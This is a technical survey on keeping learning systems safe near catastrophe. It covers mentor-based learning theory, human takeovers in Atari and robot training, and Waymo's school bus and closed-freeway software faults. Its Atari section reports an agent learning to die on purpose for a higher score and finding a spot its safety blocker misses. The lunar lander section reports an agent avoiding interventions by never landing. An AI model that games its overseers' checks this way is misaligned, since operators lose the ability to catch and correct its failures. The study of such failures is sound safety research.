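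The required β depends on the agent's initial beliefs. The probability of success is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, and guaranteeing a 90% chance of success requires a β of 99.99%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

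The theorem also assumes that the true model and its twin are among the models the agent holds, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. If the mentor causes the disaster even once, the agent no longer has a precedent to respect. Cohen and Hutter add that nobody can run the agent in practice unless its set of models is very simple. They also prove only what happens in the long run, so an operator could not use the result to plan how much of the mentor's time the agent will need.

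One advantage is that the mentor only has to behave safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who watches a machine and intervenes may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the supervisor would never carry out.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not need models of the whole world. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances over the whole run. This is much stricter than requiring a good average, because actions that are each 99.9% safe leave only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe.

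The central assumption is local generalisation, which means that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. More precisely, if the learner copies the mentor's action from another situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the situations. If L is 0.01 and the distance is 2, copying lowers that chance by at most two percentage points.

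This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds about a 0.0025% risk on average, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000.

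The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and that the set has a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which are standard measures of complexity. With the VC dimension, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't pick exactly the hardest ones.

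The algorithm usually follows the policies that have best matched the mentor's answers, but it occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep learning. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has shown the proposed action. The random queries keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. The main theorem is that the added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps with a query both approach zero as the run gets longer.

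That can take a very long time. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the limit on questions in a run of *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is about 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and 720,000 when *n* is 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so a practical system would need a much more compact way to judge similarity.

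A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, covers actions that permanently change which situations come next. The learner must both avoid catastrophe and do its job well, and it can never start again. Under similar assumptions, its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and how often it asks for help both still fall to zero.

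All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. Their algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers, not from near-misses, because they consider it unrealistic to observe the exact probability of a catastrophe, although they allow that some close calls may be detectable.

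### How much evidence rare events require

Once the mentor steps back, the operator needs evidence that the system is safe on its own. When failures are rare, the rule of three (3/*n*) shows how much evidence is needed.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same, which is unlikely over 12.5 years.

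When failures are rarer, a learner needs more tries to detect an unsafe option, but it goes through about the same number of failures. In the earlier example, the limit was one unsafe result in 10 tries, and the corrected bound of 145 tries included about 15 unsafe results. If the limit is one in a million, and the test compares it with half that rate, the bound rises to about 15.5 million tries but still includes about 15 unsafe results. An operator who waits for this standard of proof may have to accept about 15 serious failures, however rare they are. Acting after two or three reduces the harm but causes more false alarms.

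### Crossings before a repair

Noticing a fault doesn't remove it. Suppose a fleet of vehicles has one fault that makes it cross a safety boundary at a steady rate, and the operator notices after *k* crossings. Engineers then need several weeks to repair it, while the fleet keeps driving. The crossings during the repair equal the rate per mile, times the miles per week, times the number of weeks. Adding the crossings that came before gives:

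expected crossings = *k* + rate × distance per week × weeks to repair

In an invented example, a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and crosses the limit once per million miles. The operator notices the fault after three crossings (*k* = 3) and takes six weeks to repair it. At 4 crossings a week, the fleet has 24 more during the repair, for a total of 27. If the operator stops the activity as soon as it notices the fault, the total is 3.

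| Change to the example | Expected crossings |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| The operator notices after one crossing | 25 |
| The repair takes one week | 7 |
| The fleet drives twice as far each week | 51 |
| The operator detects only one crossing in ten | 54 |
| The activity stops on detection | 3 |

In this example, the operator notices the fault after less than a week on average, so faster detection would save little time. Repair time matters much more. With a larger fleet, the operator notices the fault sooner, but more crossings happen during the wait for the repair.

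The formula assumes that the rate and the weekly distance stay constant, and that the first repair works and introduces no new fault. Except in the row on detection, it also assumes that the operator hears of every crossing. Chance alone could easily move the total of 27 up or down by five. The formula counts all crossings equally, although hitting a pedestrian is much worse than stopping too close to a kerb.

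Stopping means people lose the service while engineers work on the fault. The operator may be able to reduce this loss by stopping only the dangerous part, for example by closing one type of road to the vehicles. Even an immediate stop cannot bring the total below *k*, so if one crossing could kill someone, the operator needs a warning before the first crossing.

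## Robots that learn from human takeovers

A person watching a machine can sometimes block a dangerous action before it takes effect. This gives the machine an example of what lies past its safety boundary, ideally without the machine ever crossing it. But people can't watch a machine forever, and they don't always step in exactly at the boundary.

### Blocking actions in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with software that was learning to play three Atari video games. Since losing at Atari harms nobody, they declared certain outcomes to be catastrophes, and the software had to learn each game without causing any:

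- In Pong, the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the player shoots their own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the player's bird loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the person watching needs no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been unsuitable, because the mistake that causes it may come hundreds of frames earlier.

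The experiment had three stages.

1. For 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The software received a penalty for proposing it. A computer recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the researcher blocked it.
2. The researchers paused the game and used these records to train a classifier, the "Blocker", to predict which actions a person would block. It scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. Because missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, the threshold can start very low and rise only until the software is able to learn the game.
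3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker was thus an early safety filter. It learned from failures that a person had prevented, whereas later filters often learn from recorded failures.

The software caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other learning programs, including one they had trained to seek the forbidden zone.

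In Road Runner, oversight cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. At the lower rate, a run of 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. In this game, learning software tends to learn to die at exactly the right moment, because this lets it repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the software found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker missed this, presumably because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

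The researchers then checked the 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a small amount of human error had raised it twentyfold. This was hard to predict from the low death rate early in training, because the Blocker's weakness mattered only once the software changed its behaviour.

### Why a penalty was not enough

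Saunders and colleagues also tested software that was penalized for catastrophes but no longer blocked from causing them after the initial supervised period. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the software could gain in a game. The penalized software caused far fewer catastrophes than software without oversight, but it did not appear to be on course to stop causing them in any of the three games.

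They traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the software avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty. The network gradually forgets the penalty until the software enters the zone again and relearns it.

Another possible explanation was that the software chose its actions partly at random. To test this, the researchers counted how often the software tried to enter the zone while the Blocker was protecting it:

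| Catastrophic attempts per game of Pong | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Software chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Software always takes its top choice | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both cases. Even after the software had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

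Any system that keeps learning during use has this problem, because it can forget a limit it once respected. A separate safety filter avoids this if engineers leave it unchanged, but the learner may still find a gap in the filter, as Road Runner shows.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

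In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the software tried something catastrophic once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That comes to about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

The software made so many attempts because it had not yet learned to avoid the zone. Once it had, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A system that starts out safer therefore provides evidence about its boundary more slowly.

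Some games would take even longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and learning software might need 100 million frames just to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervision would take a year or more. At the Pong pace of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to other Atari games.

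One suggestion was to use software that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. Another was to call the person only when the software approaches danger or something unfamiliar. This is difficult because the component that calls the person must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

### Learning from a fleet's takeovers

By 2026, researchers were using takeovers on physical robots, but mainly to make the robots better at their tasks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four tasks involved restocking shelves, freezers and coolers in a grocery shop. The other four, which typically took three to five minutes each, were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. All the robots shared one vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images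 and a written instruction into movements.

The model first learned from 652.5 hours of recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The fleet then worked for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. An operator took over whenever they judged that a robot needed correcting. A central computer trained the model on both the robots' own work and the takeovers, and sent out a new version every 50 training steps.

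The learning method stores the operator's movements during a takeover like any others, with no special label. The reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. If a robot is about to knock over a teacup, but the operator takes over in time and the tea is served, the attempt gets a reward of 1, which doesn't show that a person prevented an accident.

The trained model scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.76 for a model that had learned only from demonstrations. This average combines two measures. For the grocery tasks, the score is the share of successful attempts. For the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 if the robot did it cleanly, 0.5 if it had a small flaw or needed one retry, and 0 if it failed. The trained model averaged 0.91 on the long tasks.

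### Corrections as a constraint

Copying an operator's corrections can make a robot perform worse. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with a robot that succeeded in 90% of trials at the last, precise phase of plugging in a phone charger. After training with DAgger, an established method that imitates corrections, its success rate fell to 63%.

In their own method, BEE, the corrections limit how the robot may move, but it does not have to copy them. It has three parts:

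- A vision-language-action model, which stays fixed during this training, proposes a movement.
- A correction model predicts how the operator would change that proposal, and how much such changes vary for each joint.
- A third network adjusts the proposal to improve the chance of success. It has to stay close to the predicted correction for joints that the operator corrects consistently, and has more freedom for the others.

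For each joint, the method takes the difference between the chosen movement and the predicted correction, divides it by the spread of the corrections and squares the result. In the phone task, the average of these squares should be at most 0.3.

For example, suppose the corrections have a spread of 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another. If the robot deviates by 0.05 on the first joint and 0.15 on the second, both squares are 0.25, so the movement is allowed. Swapping the two deviations raises the average to about 1.14, far over the limit. In the phone task, the spread differed about threefold between the most and least consistent joints.

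The training enforces this limit with an adjustable penalty, so the robot can still violate it. The share of violations settled well above zero, which Zhao and colleagues expected because corrections kept revealing new disagreements between the robot and the operator.

| Task | Success before BEE | Success after BEE | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 12% |
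| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 85% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 90% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 90% | 27% |

BEE uses the operator's behaviour to decide what is allowed, so it does not measure danger directly. If an operator always moves a joint the same way out of habit, the constraint is tight even if other movements would be harmless. The constraint loosens when corrections vary, which is reasonable if several movements are equally good but not if the operator is unsure which are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse, which is likely to include rare and dangerous situations.

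### Deciding when to step in

Takeovers are easier to interpret if the operator follows a stated rule. In the BEE experiments, operators took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from alone. Operators still had to guess what the robot could recover from.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, list more specific cues. Their robot has to fit a prefabricated window into a wall opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. The robot, wall and window were simulated, but a real person supervised the training live. This installer took over on seeing any of these signs:

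- The visible gap between the window and the opening disappears.
- The window stops moving in, or stays in contact with the wall without progress.
- It touches on one side only, which suggests that it is wedging.
- The suction grip becomes unstable.
- The robot repeatedly tries to reinsert the window.

The installer judged these signs only from the camera images and robot measurements that the software also received. This matters because software can't learn to reproduce a decision that depends on information it doesn't receive, such as a creaking sound.

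Jin and colleagues distinguish two reasons for stepping in. A "safety takeover" prevents a jam that the robot probably could not undo in time. A "coverage intervention" happens in a controlled, low-risk situation, such as a slight misalignment near the opening, and gives the software an example of recovery that it would rarely encounter alone. This is a small, deliberate search near the boundary, so it does not mean that the robot was in danger. The learning algorithm receives both kinds of takeover in the same form, so unless the installer also records the reason for each one, counting them all as near-misses would give too high a number.

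Training lasted three hours, and the installer was in control for 12 minutes when the window started in a prepared position and 15 when it started on the ground. The robot then seated the window in all 100 unassisted test attempts. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. One person gave all the demonstrations and did all the takeovers, so nobody knows whether a second installer would have interpreted the cues the same way.

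### What a takeover marks

A takeover shows that a person was unwilling to let the machine continue, but not what would have happened if it had.

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a glass and needs 5 centimetres to stop, so its safety boundary is 5 centimetres from the glass. A nervous operator takes over at 20 centimetres. If the robot treats this as the boundary, its limit will be much too cautious. A more relaxed operator takes over at 2 centimetres, when the arm is already past the boundary and will hit the glass unless the operator can pull it aside. A robot that learns from this takeover will set its limit too close. If both operators supervise the same fleet, one will interrupt movements that the other allows, so the robots will receive contradictory labels for the same positions.

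Reaction time is another source of error. The robots in Wang and colleagues' study receive 30 movement commands per second. If an operator takes half a second to react, the takeover comes 15 commands after the one that prompted it. Safety monitors in automated cars have the same difficulty at higher speeds.

The absence of a takeover is also ambiguous, because the operator may have judged the movement safe, looked away, or been busy with another robot. In the Atari study, the classifier learned to treat every unblocked action as safe, so whenever the person missed a catastrophe, it learned to let similar ones through.

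After a takeover, the operator's first movements can be poor examples for the robot to learn from. *ROVE* (2026) examines this with a humanoid robot that learns to erase a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. When the robot seems about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. An operator in a virtual reality headset then matches their pose to the robot's and takes control through motion capture. Even skilled operators often hesitate, pull the hand back or struggle for a while from the bad position. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

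If an attempt fails without a takeover, the training method gives a large penalty at the end of the attempt. If there is a takeover, it gives the same penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. If the penalty came at the moment of takeover instead, the hesitant movements would follow the penalty and look like the start of a successful recovery, so the robot would learn to value them.

On the whiteboard task, with other settings equal, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%) with the later penalty placement and 10 of 20 (50%) with the earlier one. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance.

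The researchers' test of another method, HG-DAgger, gives better evidence that the operator's movements are poor examples. HG-DAgger treats everything the operator does during a takeover as correct. The robot trained this way often hesitated, and on both tasks it did worse than one that had learned only from demonstrations. With the researchers' own method, success rose over three rounds of takeovers and training from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

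Placing a penalty at the end of the adaptation stage may be useful when the aim is to complete the task, but that point is too late for a safety label because the danger began before the operator took control.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the job

Another approach ignores what the operator does after taking over and trains the robot to behave so that takeovers aren't needed. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses what such a robot can learn.

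They describe a supervisor by φ(*s*, *a*), the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it affects how often each combination of situation and action occurs. A policy's intervention rate is the average of φ, weighted by those frequencies.

Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. The points fill a many-sided solid called a polytope. Because the intervention rate is a weighted average, it changes linearly across the polytope. Its lowest value therefore occurs on a face, which may be a corner, an edge or a large flat side.

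How much the robot can learn depends on the size of this face. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face is a single point, and a robot that avoids interventions has to behave perfectly. If the supervisor stops only one particular mistake, the face contains many policies, including bad ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. When that difference is small, avoiding interventions is enough to do the job well.

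A simulated lunar lander illustrates the problem. The supervisor stops the lander whenever it descends too quickly near the ground. It can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never going near the ground. When the software learned only to avoid interventions, the lander stayed in the air.

A lander that stays in the air is safe by the supervisor's rule, so the interventions taught it something about safety but not how to land. A falling takeover rate is therefore hard to interpret. The robot may have learned where its boundary is, stopped doing the work that brought it near it, or, as in Road Runner, found a kind of failure that its overseer misses.

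Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, which also uses the robot's earlier policy. It minimises

intervention rate + ω × departure from the earlier policy

where ω sets how strongly the robot sticks to what it did before. Even a poor lander has some tendency to land, and the second term preserves it. They prove that the policy that minimises this sum never has a higher intervention rate than the earlier one.

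In simulation, RIFT landed successfully under the rule that had left the other lander in the air. It also still worked when the researchers delayed every intervention by a fixed number of steps, whereas the avoidance-only method got worse. Random false alarms and missed interventions did little harm to RIFT's performance.

RIFT needs an earlier policy that contains some information about the task. In one test, the earlier policy had been trained only to avoid interventions and happened to succeed almost half the time. RIFT hardly changed that success rate.

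All these supervisors were programs following a known rule, so they made only the errors the researchers had chosen. The study did not test RIFT with human supervisors, who may get tired or trust a robot more after a week without problems.

### When the fleet outgrows its supervisors

Larger robot fleets face the same labour problem as the Atari study, because people must watch each additional robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that adding robots that learned from human corrections initially improved performance on three difficult tasks. The gains then levelled off on two of them, and performance declined on the third, assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that one reason may be the limited number of people available to monitor and correct the robots.

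They therefore used corrections only in the initial training. After that, operators monitored the robots for safety, reset the workspace and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When an attempt failed, a computer took up to three seconds of the recording, stopping about a third of a second before the end. It searched the fleet's successful attempts, the only ones the robots copied, for similar moments and trained the shared model on those more often.

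With 96 robots, success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (118 of 120 trials) on two robots that had contributed no data. The search accounted for much of the improvement, at least in a smaller test with 16 robots, where success was 86.7% with the search and 64.2% without it.

This method needs much less human labour, but an attempt has to fail before it can guide the training. A human takeover can prevent the failure. Failing is acceptable if the robot only creases a box, but not if it breaks something valuable or hurts someone. The label also records only that the attempt failed, not when the trouble began. A phone-packaging attempt can last about two minutes, so the three-second recording may miss a dangerous movement near the start.

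### What the success rates leave out

These studies mostly measure whether the robot did its job. What they record about harm is limited:

| Study | Setting | Main measures | Damage, collisions or near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 real robots | Task score, time per task | No counts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Real two-armed robot, one simulated task | Success, share of steps under human control | No counts |
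| *ROVE* | Real humanoid robot | Success | No counts |
| Jin and colleagues | Simulated robot | Success, time, takeover minutes, stage of failure | Not among the main measures |
| Pronovost and colleagues | Simulated machines and supervisor | Task performance | Not among the main measures |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Up to 96 real robots | Success, equipment faults | Fault log without a collision category |

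Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model execution safety. Jin and colleagues simulate the window as a rigid panel, so the robot could not crack it however hard it pushed.

Whether a robot completes a task doesn't show whether it crossed the safety boundary. An attempt at the phone-charging task succeeds if the charger ends up in the socket, even if the robot scraped the phone on the way, and fails if the robot stops harmlessly just short of the socket. A robot with a 95% success rate could therefore have crossed the boundary on every attempt or on none.

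The closest thing to a safety record is the fault log from one day's work by the 96-robot fleet, which lists 30 incidents on 22 robots in 9,834 attempts. Nineteen began with a computer or network fault, nine with a hardware fault in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors, and two with a robot that was not ready. A collision that damaged a joint might appear among the hardware faults, but one that damaged only the product would probably not appear.

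Takeover rates don't measure how often a robot came close to causing harm. Zhao and colleagues count the share of steps under human control, so one takeover of 300 steps has the same effect on the rate as 30 takeovers of 10 steps. The 65% rate for the cloth task means that a person controlled the robot for most of the training steps.

In the Atari study, Saunders and colleagues could count every boundary crossing because they had defined the boundary beforehand and could check for crossings in the game. Researchers could do something similar with physical robots by setting limits on contact force and on which objects the robot may touch, then recording every violation with sensors that don't depend on the operator. They could also ask operators to note why they took over. In a simulation, they could replay the same situation without the takeover to see whether the operator was right to worry.

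## Waymo's robotaxis, school buses and closed freeways

The robots in the takeover studies worked near people who could stop them. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so there is usually no one to stop its software from making a dangerous choice. The company finds out afterwards from its own monitoring, a camera on a school bus, the police or a video on social media.

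Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, and they have driven into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. The safety boundaries were already known in both cases, since Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and cones mark a closed lane. Waymo still had to discover when its own software would break these rules, and it did so by accident.

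### An update that made cars pass school buses

Waymo gave its account of the school bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States.

The software has long included features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, an encounter with a school bus could go wrong in these steps:

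1. The bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side.
2. The Waymo car slows down or stops.
3. Using the new predictions, the software calculates that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It gives clearing the way priority over staying still.
5. The car drives on while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

The fault came from combining better predictions, which are normally an improvement, with old features that had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but none of that driving tested the new predictions together with the old rule about blocking buses. The law on school buses had not changed, but the update created new situations in which the cars would break it.

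It is difficult to retest everything that a change to a car's predictions could affect, because its decisions about when to yield, merge or wait all depend on what it predicts other road users will do.

In the first known incident, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring, and the police did not issue a ticket.

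NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a more alarming event in Atlanta on the same date. A car came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove down the road past its other side. The car in the recall report only slowed, so it may have been a different one.

NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its file contained one incident, but the agency thought there had very likely been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

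### The hotfix and the recall

In October, Waymo's engineers were already examining a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They identified the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

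Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The citations were all from 25 September to 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The expected-crossings formula gives about four more citations for the two and a half weeks between the decision and the end of the installation. There were more crossings than citations, since the first known event did not lead to a citation.

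A recall in the United States is a manufacturer's formal report that its vehicles have a safety defect, together with a plan to correct it. If the defect is in software, the manufacturer can send the correction to the cars remotely. Waymo owns all of its cars, so it had no customers to notify. All 3,067 affected cars already had the new software when Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. Waymo filed the report eight days later.

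The filing therefore did not change the cars. It is useful because it commits the company to a public description of the defect, the remedy and the dates, which the regulator can compare with what happens later. It also lists the defect as present in 100% of the vehicles it covers, because every copy of a program has the same fault. With a mechanical part, a manufacturer may expect only a small share to be faulty.

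Before deciding on a recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall report does not give those rates or Waymo's own rate.

### The school district's count

The Austin Independent School District in Texas, which has cameras on its buses, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November 2025. One was a near-miss in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

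Austin's 19 violations exceed the 12 citations in the recall report, although the recall covered every city. Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this fault. The other Austin cases may have had another cause, or may not have led to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault. If some had another cause, the hotfix would not have prevented those.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's lawyers, who cited five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November as evidence that the updates were "clearly not working as intended." This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Waymo installed the hotfix between 5 and 17 November and the cars involved may still have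 been running the old software.

NHTSA followed up on the request. In an email of 24 November titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop service at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall but refused to suspend service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

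The violations continued after the installation was complete. A district spokesperson quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* put the total at 20 on 1 December. School Transportation News reports 24 by mid-January, and Education Week (2026) reports 23 at about the same time. Education Week also reports that the schools in Atlanta, too, had asked Waymo to stay away at pick-up and drop-off times.

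Austin recorded 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and about five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holiday. The violations continued, though their rate may have fallen. The numbers are too small to be sure, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings on it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

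At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no barrier between the two directions. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

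The Waymo car's software sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

In the original fault, a car drove on because the software wrongly prioritized clearing the way. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped and moved again only after a person gave it the wrong answer. The November hotfix could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this. The case also illustrates a limit in the theory of learners that ask a mentor for help, because their safety guarantees are only as good as the mentor.

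If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would have waited unnecessarily, perhaps for a minute, whereas a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death. One safeguard against a wrong "No" would be to require two agents to agree before the car may move. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both agents would see the same pictures and could misread them in the same way.

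The violation also happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to operate, so Waymo would have avoided it by agreeing to the request.

### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 in the recall, perhaps because some cars have since left service.

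Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the opening document. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. NHTSA has closed that investigation and will use the query to assess the remedy and find out what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the fix failed, but it could demand a new or wider recall. The total number of incidents is confidential.

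"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the hotfix, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following eight months of school, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to just under 4. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

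But the remedy was meant to stop the cars from driving on, and a lower rate would still mean that they sometimes did. Either the original fault survived in some situations, or other faults, such as the remote assistant's mistake, lead to the same result. Engineers would have to correct these two kinds of failure differently, so the causes NHTSA finds will be more useful than the count.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, so school buses were running less for part of that period. A citation also requires someone to record and report the violation. In Austin the buses' own cameras do this, but a district without such cameras would miss many violations. The reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, around four months after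 Waymo finished installing the fix.

Waymo could offer stronger evidence by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since March and how many they passed illegally. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the highest plausible violation rate at about one in 1,000 encounters. A fleet of this size may well have had that many.

### Into closed freeway lanes

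Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California. The first known problems with closures occurred in Phoenix, Arizona, in April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation identifies and responds to closures.

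On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the open one. Waymo said the software may not have recognised the construction zone, may have treated avoiding other hazards on the freeway as more important than staying out, or both.

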